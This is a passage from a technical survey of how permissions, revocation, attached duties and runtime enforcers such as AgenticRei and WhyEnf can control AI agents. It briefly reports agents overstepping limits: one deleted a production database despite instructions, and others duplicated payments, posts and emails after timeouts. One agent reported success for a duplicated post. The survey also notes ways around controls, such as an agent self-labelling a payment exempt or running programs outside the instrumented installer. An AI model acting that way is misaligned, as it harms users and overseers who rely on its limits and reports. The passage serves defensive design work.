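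Zhou and Zhang recommend an atomic reservation, in which the system checks the counter and sets the item aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. When agent A reserves the item, the counter drops to 0 at once, and agent B's request fails before any order reaches the shop. The 2009 model of Katt and colleagues can express the limit, since one of its rule types sets a maximum number of uses for a group of subjects, here one purchase for A and B together. But the software that stores the counter still has to make the reservation atomic.

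The system also has to decide when to release a reservation. If agent A's order times out, the shop may or may not have processed it. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the item A may already have bought and not treating it as still available. Treating it as available could lead to a second purchase, as could a retry by A. Their approach is safe, but it can leave the task stuck, with nothing bought and no permission left to buy, until the shop confirms what happened.

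### What revocation can and can't stop

How much revocation achieves depends on how far the action has gone. As Zhou and Zhang explain, withdrawing access to a data source blocks future reads, but copies the agent has already stored need separate controls on their use and release. Once the agent has submitted a request to another service, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request, and only the service can prevent the effect. If the agent has already delivered information to someone, revocation can't undo the disclosure.

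If the agent has handed the patch on host 12 to an installer, revoking the agent's credential stops the agent's next call but not the installer. The 2 seconds in the worked example must therefore cover the time it takes to stop the installer, which is often longer than the time it takes to revoke the credential. Stopping the installer may also do damage, since a half-patched host can be in a worse state than a patched or unpatched one.

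The system can check permission again just before a waiting action runs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. In the paper's example, the system approves a trading order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still send the order. An enforcement point placed directly in front of the broker rejects it because its version number is out of date, and the agent needs a complete new authorisation under version 42.

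In this example, the evidence about what the agent can safely do has changed, though the policy and the agent have not. Shajari also allows responses short of full revocation. After a severe market disruption, a trading agent might get smaller limits, need human approval for each trade, or only be allowed to make recommendations, and it could regain its authority later. Shajari tested the rejection of outdated orders in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, so the evidence covers one kind of work and no real market. The protection also depends on how the receiving system commits a change. If the version can change between the last check and the trade, there is still a smaller gap in which an outdated order can go through.

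Delegation makes it harder to establish whom to stop. Suppose agents A and B have both delegated authority to agent C, and the company revokes the link from A to C. *VERA* (2026) defines the set of agents that should lose their authority as

*S* = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ *R*)

where *G* is the network of delegations, *R* is the set of revoked links, and reach gives all the agents that a chain of valid delegations leads to. The symbol ∖ means "without". Agent C isn't in *S*, because the chain through B still leads to it, so C may go on patching. The formula applies only where one valid chain is enough. If the policy requires both A and B to authorise C, the company needs a different calculation. And working out *S* doesn't deliver the news to the agents in it, which is a separate task with delays of its own.

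### Beyond before, during and after

Hariri argues that the fixed cycle of phases before, during and after access is too rigid for three reasons. First, some uses need other phases, such as the collection, retention, processing and destruction of personal data under data protection rules. Second, some uses need a pause. A drop in a user's trust score may justify withholding access until the score recovers, but revocation in the original model is final for that access. Third, some uses need monitoring outside the middle phase. A smart vehicle that loses an authorisation on the road still has to carry out safety measures, and the system should keep monitoring it until it has done so.

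If the isolation of host 12 ends while the agent is patching it, the original model moves the access to "revoked", and the agent loses its right to act on the host. Someone may then need to undo the half-finished patch, and the agent that started it could be best placed to do so. But under the fixed cycle, the agent would have to make a new request, which the same rule would deny because the host is no longer isolated.

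Hariri's extension, UCON+, lets the designer choose the phases of an access, which it represents as a finite automaton (states with rules for moving between them). For the patch, a designer could add a "paused" state and a "rolling back" state. If isolation ends, the installer pauses at the next safe point. If the host is isolated again within two minutes, the patch resumes. Otherwise the access moves to "rolling back", where the agent may only remove the partial patch.

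UCON+ also has rules for accepting attribute values, because the original model relies on those values coming from trustworthy sources. Park and Sandhu recognized this requirement but left it to implementers. Agents make an explicit rule necessary. The report that host 12 is isolated should come from the equipment that isolates it, and the system should ignore any such report from the agent trying to patch the host.

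The flexibility makes a system harder to specify correctly. Hariri's thesis describes UCON+ without a full formal specification. *Specifying a Usage Control System* attempts one and identifies difficulties with continuous control, obligations and simultaneous access, which also cause trouble with agents. Hariri built prototypes for data sharing between companies, a cloud data store, smart vehicles and the conversion of digital credentials. The prototypes show that one engine can run quite different cycles, but none controlled an agent that chooses its own steps.

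A custom cycle can also include a separate phase for notifying the security officer. When the installation ends, the access moves to "notice due" and a 60-second timer starts. If the notice appears in the log in time, the access closes. Otherwise, it moves to "breach" and the system refuses the agent's next installation. Package X stays on the host either way, unless the designer adds a state in which the system removes it.

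## Attaching duties to permissions

A timer can detect a missing notice only if someone has already specified who must send it, to whom and by when. Another view on enforcement is that these details belong in the policy itself, next to the permission that creates the duty. Whoever writes "the agent may install software" should also write what the agent must do after installing it.

Attaching a duty to a permission lets the company change the duty without changing a program. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006), in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, explain that developers traditionally hard-coded such duties into applications, whereas a company can quickly correct a policy when it finds a flaw. The approach also keeps events in the order the company wanted, so the notice can report what the agent actually installed.

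### Duties as part of a rule

Bettini and colleagues attached to each rule a formula listing what must happen before and after the decision. They distinguished the later duties from the postconditions of software engineering. A postcondition is something a function must make true by the time it finishes. An access-control system finishes releasing a loan within moments, but the borrower is responsible for the repayments, which may continue for years.

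In one of their examples, a manager wants to change the terms of a contract on a trading website. A manager who can read the contract may change it after completing a stricter registration and notifying the supplier, and must then sign within five days if the other side accepts the changes. A manager who issued the contract only has to register. Someone who qualifies under both rules gets the formula

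(strict registration ∧ notify supplier ∧ sign within 5 days) ∨ registration

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

The system then adds up the weights of the requirements in each set and picks the set with the lowest total. If the three requirements on the left weigh 3, 1 and 4 and plain registration weighs 2, the totals are 8 and 2, so the system only requires the manager to register. The same method could offer an agent two routes to an installation, one with prior approval and one with a later notice. The agent would normally get the lower-weight route, so the policy author must find both acceptable.

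### Obligations in XACML

XACML standardized a way to attach duties to an access decision. A policy author can attach an obligation to a rule or to a whole policy, and the decision point returns it along with "Permit" or "Deny". The author can also attach advice, which the enforcement point may ignore.

An enforcement point must refuse access if it can't fulfil an obligation that comes with a "Permit", but the matching rule for denials can let a denied request through. OASIS defines a "permit-biased" enforcement point, which allows requests unless it receives a denial. It may deny access only if it can fulfil the obligations that come with the denial. Suppose a policy author attaches "alert the security team" to the denial of a risky installation, and the enforcement point can't send alerts. Under a literal reading of the standard, the installation goes ahead.

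XACML doesn't define what any particular duty means. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that no longer depends on XML, doesn't either, so the people who write the policy and the people who run the enforcement point must agree on the meanings privately. Timing has also been a problem. A message on the OASIS mailing list describes a proposal for an attribute called "Chronicle" to record when an obligation applies. The XACML group wasn't ready to standardise timing and recommended a different identifier for each timing, so one duty could need three identifiers.

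If the enforcement point can't fulfil a duty and refuses access, the official decision is still "Permit". According to a reply on the OASIS mailing list, the decision point can't detect the refusal.

*On practical specification and enforcement of obligations* (Li, Chen and Bertino, 2012) concludes that XACML treats obligations largely as black boxes. The paper models each obligation as a state machine that exchanges events with the access-control system and the outside world. For the install rule, this machine could work like the "notice due" phase of a custom UCON+ cycle, but its states would belong to the duty rather than the access. The paper's prototype, ExtXACML, accepts new modules for new types of duty and, unlike standard XACML, defines how to track a duty after the decision.

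### Whether the agent can perform the duty

A system can track a duty correctly but assign it to someone who can't perform it. According to Irwin and colleagues, the model of Bettini and colleagues assumes that duties never require a permission, so people can always fulfil them. This assumption fails for AI agents, because a duty such as sending an email requires a tool call, which an enforcement point can block.

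Irwin and colleagues write a duty as

obl(*s*, *a*, *O*, [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ])

which means that subject *s* must perform action *a* on the objects *O* between times *t*ₛ and *t*ₑ. For the install rule, that gives obl(ops-agent, notify, officer, [0, 60]). The duty is pending until the agent either fulfils it or violates it by missing the deadline. It is invalid if the deadline had already passed when the system assigned it. The deadline is essential, because without one there is no moment at which anyone can say that the agent has failed.

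Before it allows an action that creates a duty, the system should consider whether the agent will be able to fulfil it. Requiring certainty is too strict. In one example from the paper, this rule stops a chief executive from editing a file because the board could in theory dismiss her within the next five minutes. But if any possibility were enough, the rule would be too lax, since a mailroom employee could take on a duty that only the chief executive can perform because the board might promote him in time.

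Their solution is to define an accountable state, in which each person will have the permissions to fulfil their duties as long as everyone else fulfils theirs. The first person to miss a duty is then responsible for the failure. In a strongly accountable state, each person can perform a duty at any moment in its time window. In a weakly accountable state, they are only guaranteed to be able to perform it at the deadline.

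Consider every sequence of events in which people do only what their duties require and never miss a deadline. A state is strongly accountable if, in every such sequence, some rule permits the person to perform each pending duty at every moment in its window. A state is weakly accountable if this permission is guaranteed at the deadline, even if not earlier in the window.

The strong version suits people whose schedules the system doesn't know. Irwin and colleagues also mention an even weaker promise, that the person can perform the duty at some moment in the window. They thought this might suit automated agents that keep checking whether they can act yet. An AI agent could keep checking this way if its session lasts long enough.

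### Losing the right to send the notice

Suppose the agent asks to install package X at second 0. If it installs the package, it must notify the security officer by email by second 60, and it currently has the right to send that email. But the company is changing its email policy, and an administrator has a duty to update the agent's rights. Whether the system should allow the installation depends on when the administrator is scheduled to make that update.

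| What the administrator must do | Strongly accountable? | Weakly accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the email right between seconds 90 and 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke it between seconds 10 and 20, restore it between seconds 40 and 50 | No | Yes |
| Revoke it between seconds 30 and 90 | No | No |

With the temporary revocation, an agent that tries to send the notice at second 30 will fail through nobody's fault, but it can still send it at second 60. With the permanent revocation that may start at second 30, the agent could wait until second 60, as the rule allows, and then have no right to send anything. The system should refuse the installation or shorten the notice period to 29 seconds, which makes the state accountable again.

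An unplanned policy change is harder to handle. Suppose the agent has installed the package, and at second 20 the administrator decides to withdraw its email right. The check at second 0 doesn't cover this withdrawal, because it considers only actions that duties require. Irwin and colleagues propose that the system check the withdrawal before it takes effect. The system could then refuse the withdrawal, cancel the agent's duty or transfer the duty to someone else, and they suggest that the policy should specify which of these to do.

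For a routine change, the system could postpone the withdrawal until the agent has sent the notice. If the administrator is acting because an attacker has taken over the agent, the system should allow the withdrawal and transfer the duty to the administrator. Postponing the withdrawal would be dangerous in that case, and if the duty were cancelled, the security officer would not be told about a suspicious installation.

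### The cost of checking

Without restrictions on the system, no algorithm can always determine whether a state is accountable. Irwin and colleagues prove this with a system in which each duty is to run one step of a program, and fulfilling it creates a duty to run the next step. If the program halts, the next duty is impossible to fulfil. An algorithm that could always check accountability could therefore also determine whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

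The check is fast if three conditions hold:

- Fulfilling a duty never creates another duty.
- People can gain permissions but never lose them.
- The order of any two actions makes no difference to the result.

With *n* pending duties and *m* policy rules, checking weak accountability then takes time proportional to *nm*, and checking strong accountability takes time proportional to *n*²*m*. For 100 duties and 50 rules, these formulas give 5,000 and 500,000 steps. If any of the conditions fails, the general problem is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

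The condition on permissions rules out revocation, so it excludes every case in the table above. Irwin and colleagues therefore studied a more specific system in which actions can grant and revoke individual rights. Its main restriction is that an action that creates duties can't itself be a duty. The install rule meets this restriction, since installing creates a duty and notifying doesn't.

In that system, checking strong accountability takes polynomial time, proportional to at most *n*⁴*m*², where *m* is now the size of the policy. For a policy of size 50, the formula gives 25 million steps with ten pending duties and 250 billion with 100. Checking weak accountability is coNP-hard, even though it guarantees less, because one duty may have to wait for another whose time window overlaps with it, and checking involves working out which orders are possible.

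In a strongly accountable state, a diligent agent would have permission to send a notice, but the notice still isn't guaranteed. The check also doesn't cover a mail server outage, because no duty causes it.

### AgenticRei's three steps

Joshi and colleagues use attached duties to govern AI agents. AgenticRei runs outside the language model and covers both tool calls and messages between agents. It handles each one in three steps:

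1. **Extract.** The software intercepts the call after the agent framework has checked its format, and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as (ops-agent, install, host 12). It discards credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A policy engine looks for matching rules and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny", plus any duties that come with a permission. A timeout, an error or a missing rule results in "default deny".
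3. **Apply.** The software runs or blocks the call. If it runs the call, it adds the text of the duty to the result that the agent receives. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a message about the violation.

The software also logs the matching rule and a fingerprint of the policy files, so an auditor can tell which version of the policy applied. The prototype only simulates the credential check, by matching the issuer without verifying a cryptographic signature.

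In readable form, the install policy is:

```
Permission:  any agent may install software
             if the host is managed.
             Attached duty: notify the security officer.

Duty:        the agent must notify whoever holds
             the role of security officer.

Default:     forbid anything that no rule permits.
```

AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a single host, including the searches for prohibitions and permissions and any lookup of duties. The database query took less than 1 millisecond, and the rest was communication between programs on the same machine. The engine is fast because it works out the consequences of the policy when it loads, and then only looks them up. An engine on another machine would add some network delay, but this would hardly matter for an installation that takes 40 seconds.

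An accountability check would expose a gap in this policy. The policy forbids anything that no rule permits, and no rule permits the agent to notify anyone. If AgenticRei loaded only this policy, the agent would install the software and receive the duty, but "default deny" would block the notice. The engine could treat every duty as an implicit permission, though Joshi and colleagues don't describe such a rule. A company would presumably add a separate permission to send notices. An administrator could later remove that permission without realising that a pending duty depends on it.

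The duty also doesn't specify the package or the host. If the agent installs two packages and sends one notice, we can't tell from the policy which duty is still outstanding.

### A payment, a report and an exemption

Joshi and colleagues' payments policy combines a duty with a prohibition, a dispensation and two priority rules. A payments agent must not make high-value payments on its own, but approval from the treasury lifts the ban. After an approved payment, the agent must file a report with FinCEN, the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury, unless the other party is legally exempt.

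```
Prohibition A:   the payments agent may not make a payment
                 if the transaction is high-value.

Permission B:    the payments agent may make a payment
                 if it has approval from the treasury.
                 Attached duty: C.

Duty C:          the payments agent must file a report
                 with FinCEN. (Comment: within 15 days.)

Dispensation D:  the payments agent need not file the report
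                 if the other party is exempt.

Priorities:      B overrides A.
                 D overrides C.

Default:         forbid anything that no rule permits.
```

An approved high-value payment matches both A and B, and the first priority rule settles the conflict. If the other party is exempt, both C and D apply, and the second priority rule cancels the report. A company could add a similar dispensation to the install rule, for example to waive the notice when the security officer ordered the installation.

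These rules lead to the following results:

| Payment | Result |
|---|---|
| High-value, no approval | Blocked |
| High-value, approved, ordinary recipient | Allowed, report due |
| High-value, approved, exempt recipient | Allowed, no report |
| Small, no approval | Blocked |
| Small, approved, ordinary recipient | Allowed, report due |

The results for small payments are probably not what Joshi and colleagues intended. They describe a duty to report payments above a regulatory threshold, but their rules omit the threshold, so even a small approved payment must be reported. A small payment without approval fails because the only permission requires approval. The policy is only an illustration and both mistakes are easy to fix, but they are also easy to miss. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks tools for checking a policy before use.

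The policy is meant to prevent "authority creep", in which a company gradually raises the limit on what an agent may do alone until the agent has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the limit is part of the policy, someone has to authorise raising it as a policy change. But the example policy doesn't specify an amount. Instead, the extraction software labels each payment as high-value or not before it reaches the engine. If the amount is a setting in that software, someone could raise it without changing the policy.

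The exemption has a similar weakness. If the agent's own call supplies the label "exempt", the agent can release itself from the duty to report. The label should come from a record that the agent can't edit.

### Whether other engines can express this

Joshi and colleagues claim that production engines mostly can't express such policies, and they know of none in which a duty arises because the engine permitted an action. They are right about Cedar, which can't return a duty, but the claim is too strong for XACML and its successor. In an OASIS example with the same structure as the install rule, a physician may write to a patient's record provided that someone emails the patient.

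Joshi and colleagues also make the narrower claim that XACML's obligations are instructions to the enforcement point and that nothing manages them afterwards. This criticism is fair and close to what Li and colleagues found in 2012. ExtXACML shows that an extension can add this management, although it was only a prototype.

Open Policy Agent can also return a duty, but leaves the calling software to track it. AgenticRei similarly leaves tracking to a separate component, the ObligationManager, which keeps the deadlines. A company could add a similar component to Open Policy Agent. AgenticRei's advantage is that its policy language defines what duties and dispensations mean, so each company doesn't have to invent its own definitions.

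Other engines can often reproduce the effect of a priority rule as well. In Cedar, a prohibition always wins, but the author can write the exception into the prohibition:

```
forbid (
    principal == Agent::"payments-agent",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource
)
when { context.highValue && !context.treasuryApproved };
```

Together with a rule that permits payments in general, this prohibition blocks high-value payments unless they have approval. But whoever maintains it must know about every exception. With Rei's priority rules, one department can write the prohibition, another can write the permission, and a higher authority can decide which prevails. Rei can also apply a rule to a whole class of resources, including types added later.

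The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is closer to Rei because it defines duties as part of the language. According to Joshi and colleagues, however, it does not specify how to enforce a duty or manage it over time. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, add that ODRL has no official formal semantics, which makes it hard to reason precisely about start times and deadlines. Two programs could process the same ODRL duty and reach different conclusions about whether someone has breached it.

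| Language | How an author expresses the duty | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| XACML and ACAL | As an obligation on a rule or policy | The enforcement point must fulfil it or refuse access |
| Rego | As extra data in the decision | The calling software must act on it |
| Cedar | Only as an annotation | The engine ignores it, but an application can read it |
| ODRL | As a duty in the language | The standard doesn't specify enforcement |
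| Rei, in AgenticRei | As a duty attached to a permission | AgenticRei records it, gives it to the agent and tracks the deadline |

Irwin and colleagues found that Rei's basic constructs couldn't express deadlines directly. Akaichi and colleagues note that Rei supports time constraints but does not model the states of a duty. In the payments policy, the 15-day limit appears only in a comment, which has no effect on the engine's decisions. The actual deadline is in the ObligationManager, so the two could differ without anyone noticing.

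GUCON, the framework that Akaichi and colleagues extended, puts the start time and deadline in the rule. It uses a time-stamped record of events to determine whether each duty is active, fulfilled or violated. In their hospital example, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of discharge. The install rule would work the same way, with the time limit counted from the installation.

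### Issuing a duty and fulfilling it

AgenticRei creates duties reliably because it registers the duty before returning the tool's result, without involving the language model. An agent that misreads the policy or ignores its instructions still can't stop the system from recording the duty. But Joshi and colleagues state that this covers only issuing the duty, and that discharging it depends on what the agent does next.

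The agent might not act on the notice it receives about a duty. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when a policy relies on asking a language model to comply, and describes an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. The notice has the same weakness, but AgenticRei also keeps a record of the agent's duties. If a duty is not discharged by its deadline, the ObligationManager triggers an escalation, which could alert a person.

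The prototype doesn't fully define what counts as proof that an agent has fulfilled a duty, though Joshi and colleagues plan to use signed receipts from the security officer's system. They report how quickly AgenticRei makes decisions, but not how often agents fulfil the duties they receive. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent is more likely to send a notice when the duty arrives with the tool's result than when it is in the original instructions.

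It also matters when the clock starts. Suppose the agent has 60 seconds to send the notice, counted from when the engine permits the installation. The duty reaches the agent only when the installation's result comes back. If the installation takes 40 seconds, the agent has 20 seconds left to send the notice. If it takes 70 seconds, the deadline passes before the duty reaches the agent. The company can avoid this by starting the clock when the installer finishes.

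## Having the system perform the duty

AgenticRei tells the agent about its duty and relies on the agent to perform it. Another view is that the agent shouldn't have the duty at all. When the installer reports that package X is on host 12, the enforcement layer (the enforcement point, the decision point and the software around them) can fill in an email template with the package, version, host and time and send it to the security officer.

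If the system sends the notice, the agent can't forget to do it, and the notice goes out even if the agent's session ends right after the installation. The agent needs neither an email tool nor the right to use one, so it no longer matters if an administrator withdraws that right too early. An attacker who takes over the agent can't stop the notice or change its wording unless they can also reach the enforcement layer.

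XACML has the enforcement point perform duties, but only as part of answering a request. A duty with a deadline needs software that can also act when no request has arrived.

### Monitors that can add actions

Schneider's theorem covers monitors that can only halt a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it could also change the program's actions before they take effect. They defined four types of monitor:

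- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

A good monitor has to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeyed the rule. If it only had to be sound, it could enforce almost any rule by ignoring the program and producing the same harmless actions every time.

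The value of letting a monitor add actions depends on how strictly we define transparency. Under the strict definition, the monitor must output each action of a valid run before it processes the next one. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under this definition, if the program can attempt any sequence of actions, a monitor that can insert actions (an insertion automaton) enforces only safety properties, the same class that a monitor that can only halt the program enforces. Under the looser definition, the monitor's output only has to be equivalent to the valid run.

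One example is the San Francisco cable car. A passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. When a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts the action "show ticket to driver". If the passenger shows it later anyway, the inserted action is redundant, so the result is equivalent to the original sequence.

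An edit automaton could treat the install rule similarly by replacing each install call with an installation followed by a notice. If the agent then sends its own notice, the officer gets two. That is fine if the officer ignores duplicates, but not if every notice opens a new ticket.

These automata have no clock, so they can't wait most of a minute for the agent to send its own notice and step in only if it doesn't.

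### Events a monitor can't control

Adding a clock introduces clock ticks, which a monitor can observe but not stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes such events from those a monitor can control. An administrator's change to someone's role is also only observable.

A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids any login for three time units after a failure. It can't prevent the failure, but it can block logins until enough ticks have passed. A monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request, because halting doesn't stop the clock.

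Basin and colleagues turned this into a general test, which requires any violation to become final at an event the monitor can control. An algorithm can determine whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can express the rule, although the problem is PSPACE-complete and so probably slow to solve in the worst case. No algorithm can do this for every rule written as a context-free grammar.

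A monitor that can only block events cannot enforce the install rule, because the violation becomes final at a clock tick, which it cannot block. To enforce the rule, the monitor needs a third kind of event, one it can cause.

### Acting before the deadline

Ligatti's automata add actions only in response to what the program does. *In the Nick of Time* (2016) describes proactive enforcement, in which the enforcer can also act on its own before a deadline passes. The enforcer works out the required actions from the policy, so nobody has to write a separate list of remedies. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), extended the approach to rules about particular users, files or packages. Their tool, WhyEnf, can block some events, cause others and only observe the rest. It can act in response to an event or just before any clock tick, even if the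 system has done nothing.

Suppose package X is on host 12 at second 0, the notice must reach the officer by second 60, and delivery takes 3 seconds. The notice has to leave by

60 − 3 = 57 seconds

If the enforcer's clock counts whole seconds, an action stamped 57 could happen as late as 57.9, and the notice would arrive at 60.9. The last safe stamp is therefore 56, because any action with that stamp happens before 57.

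| Second | Monitor that can only block | Enforcer that can send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allows the installation | Allows it and records that a notice is due |
| 1 to 55 | Has nothing to block | Waits for the agent's own notice |
| 56 | Has nothing to block | Sends the notice just before the clock reaches 57 |
| 60 | The rule is broken | The notice has arrived |

A monitor that can only block calls can do nothing useful at second 56. The agent isn't making a call to block, and halting it would stop the only party that could still send the notice.

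In the logic that WhyEnf uses, the rule is

□ ∀*p*, *h*. (install(*p*, *h*) → ♢[0,56] send(*p*, *h*))

which means that whenever package *p* goes onto host *h*, a notice about *p* and *h* must leave by the time the clock has counted 56 more seconds. The rule says "send" because the enforcer can cause sending but can only observe delivery. If the mail server takes 10 seconds one day, the enforcer will have followed its rule and the notice will still be late.

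The policy author can allow for this by shortening the limit. With a limit of 40, the system sends the first notice before second 41. If each attempt takes 3 seconds and a receipt confirms delivery, there is time for five more attempts before the deadline. But the agent then has less time to send a better notice of its own.

Before enforcing a rule, WhyEnf checks whether it can do so with the events it can control. If it isn't connected to a mail server, it can't cause a "send" event, so the rule fails the check. A duty also needs a deadline, because without one the enforcer could postpone it forever.

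The enforcer must also be fast enough to finish its work between ticks. Hublet and colleagues give the condition

*t* > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E

where *t* is the time between ticks, δ_S is the time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, δ_SE is the time for a message between system and enforcer, and δ_E is the enforcer's own delay, all in the worst case. If these are 200, 50 and 100 milliseconds, the total is 400 milliseconds, so a one-second clock is slow enough.

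The researchers tested WhyEnf on a log from a real system, with 5,630 events over 515 days, and seven data protection rules. WhyEnf could enforce six of them. One required the system to notify third parties within 30 days when a user asked for the deletion of data it had shared with them. When the researchers replayed the log at about 200 events per second, WhyEnf responded within 26 milliseconds on this rule. The slowest response on any rule was 96 milliseconds. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested its successor, EnfGuard, on six sets of policies and logs and found maximum rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second. Either tool should easily keep up with an agent that makes one call every two seconds. However, the WhyEnf test used a recorded log, so it measured how quickly the enforcer reached decisions, not whether a real notice arrived.

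Speed doesn't help if the enforcer isn't notified of the installation. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) points out that policies refer to abstract events, while systems perform concrete actions, and developers have to connect the two. If they connect "install" only to the installer, an agent can download a program and run it directly without triggering the duty, and the enforcer sends nothing.

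### Holding the installation until the notice arrives

A second design holds the action back until the notice has arrived. A missing notice then delays the installation but never breaks the rule.

*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents' tool calls. It treats a task as a transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or leave no lasting change, and handles each call according to whether it can reverse or postpone the effect. File edits and database writes run immediately, and Atomix reverses them if the task fails. It stages changes locally if they can be buffered. It holds back emails, money transfers and physical actions, tells the agent that they are queued, and releases them only when the transaction commits, making its changes final.

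If the company held back the whole installation, the officer would again get a notice about something that hasn't happened yet. Staging mostly avoids this. The installer could install package X on an isolated copy of host 12 and test it there. The enforcement layer would then send a notice with the exact version and the test result, and the system would switch to the new copy when the receipt arrived. If no receipt came, it would discard the copy. If the switch failed after the notice, the system would have to send a correction.

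Holding a call is awkward for agents because they usually need its result to choose the next one. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict definition of transparency for interactive programs like these, where a delay can change what the program does. An agent told that its installation of package X is "queued" can't run a test that needs the package. If the system won't release the installation until the task is finished, and the agent can't finish the task without the package, neither can proceed. The system should therefore release the installation when the notice arrives, even if the task is unfinished.

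The system must make its final check before it releases the action. *Cordon* (2026), which also proposes transactions for agents, counts an outside effect as committed once the system sends it to a service, a user or a network address. After that, the system can only try to reverse it.

### Undoing the installation if the notice fails

The third design lets the installation go ahead and removes the package if the notice doesn't arrive. This replaces the original rule with a weaker one:

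install(*p*, *h*) → ♢[0,60] (delivered(*p*, *h*) ∨ removed(*p*, *h*))

Within 60 seconds, either the notice has arrived or the package is gone. Suppose removal takes 20 seconds. The system then has to start removing the package by second 40, so the last attempt to send the notice must begin by second 37. If the system starts removal at second 60, package X stays on the host until second 80, which breaks even the weaker rule.

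Database researchers call this approach a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation that can undo its effects. Several recent systems adapt the idea to agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores the inputs, outputs and context of each step and uses them to reverse the steps when something fails. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole run as a transaction that commits only if the required conditions hold. Delivery of the notice could be one of those conditions. STRATUS, which *POLAR* (2026) summarises, has a separate undo agent with a stack of past actions. STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse a group of these actions.

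*RAC* criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to work out how to undo a step, since the model can invent the compensating operation or its inputs. For the install rule, the policy author can avoid this by writing and testing the uninstall command in advance. That is much harder when the agent chooses its own steps from a large set of tools.

Even a correct undo may leave effects behind. For example, uninstalling package X doesn't restore settings the package changed or retrieve data it sent elsewhere. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) traces many failures to effects that become irreversible, or visible to outsiders, before the system has decided whether the whole task succeeded.

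Disclosures can't be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes sending an email and posting to a public channel as irreversible for this reason. Suppose an agent may send customer records to a supplier if the company's data protection officer is notified within 60 seconds. If the notice fails, the system can ask the supplier to delete the records, but it can't erase what people have already read. The company should hold such an action or check its conditions beforehand.

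Support for undo is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. None of them tested whether a system could roll back a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. The install rule requires a similar ability, because the package has to be removed when the condition for installing it has failed.

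### Repeating an action after a timeout

All three designs have trouble when the system doesn't know whether an action worked, such as when the mail server doesn't reply. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities after a timeout: the call failed, it is still running, or it finished but the result isn't visible yet. A retry is right in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. Checking for the result may not reveal which case it is, because all three can look the same.

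*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and the call timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, published again and reported success, but the first request took effect late and the announcement appeared twice. In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini sent an email twice after a server error. The notice to the security officer could be duplicated in the same way.

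Duplicates do more harm when they are payments. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its payments and then paid the other seven. In a second run, it paid the first coworker again, which emptied the account, so the last payment came from the user's card. The task's scoring did not catch the mistake because it checked only who was paid and that each payment was $200. These cases show how agents fail after a timeout, but they don't measure how often such failures happen.

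The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If the server receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. Claude Opus 5.5 used one for a Mastodon post in the same set of tests. After a timeout, it retried without checking, and only one post appeared.

The key works only if the second request carries the same one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

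*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

where the payload is the content of the request and the timestamp bucket is the period in which it falls. A conventional program repeats the same request, so within that period the key stays the same. An agent may make a new plan after a timeout and write the request differently. If the first notice read "Package X installed on host 12" and the second reads "Host 12 now has package X", the payload differs, so the key does too, and the officer gets both. The same thing happens if the agent hands the retry to another agent, or if the retry falls into the next period.

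Keys also expire. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), the draft internet standard for these keys lets each server decide how long to keep them. If a server keeps keys for 24 hours and an agent resumes a task after a weekend, the server will treat a retried request as new. Some interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout protocol that requires one in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for the Model Context Protocol. The paper used a formal model to show that a repeated request could repeat the payment and the order.

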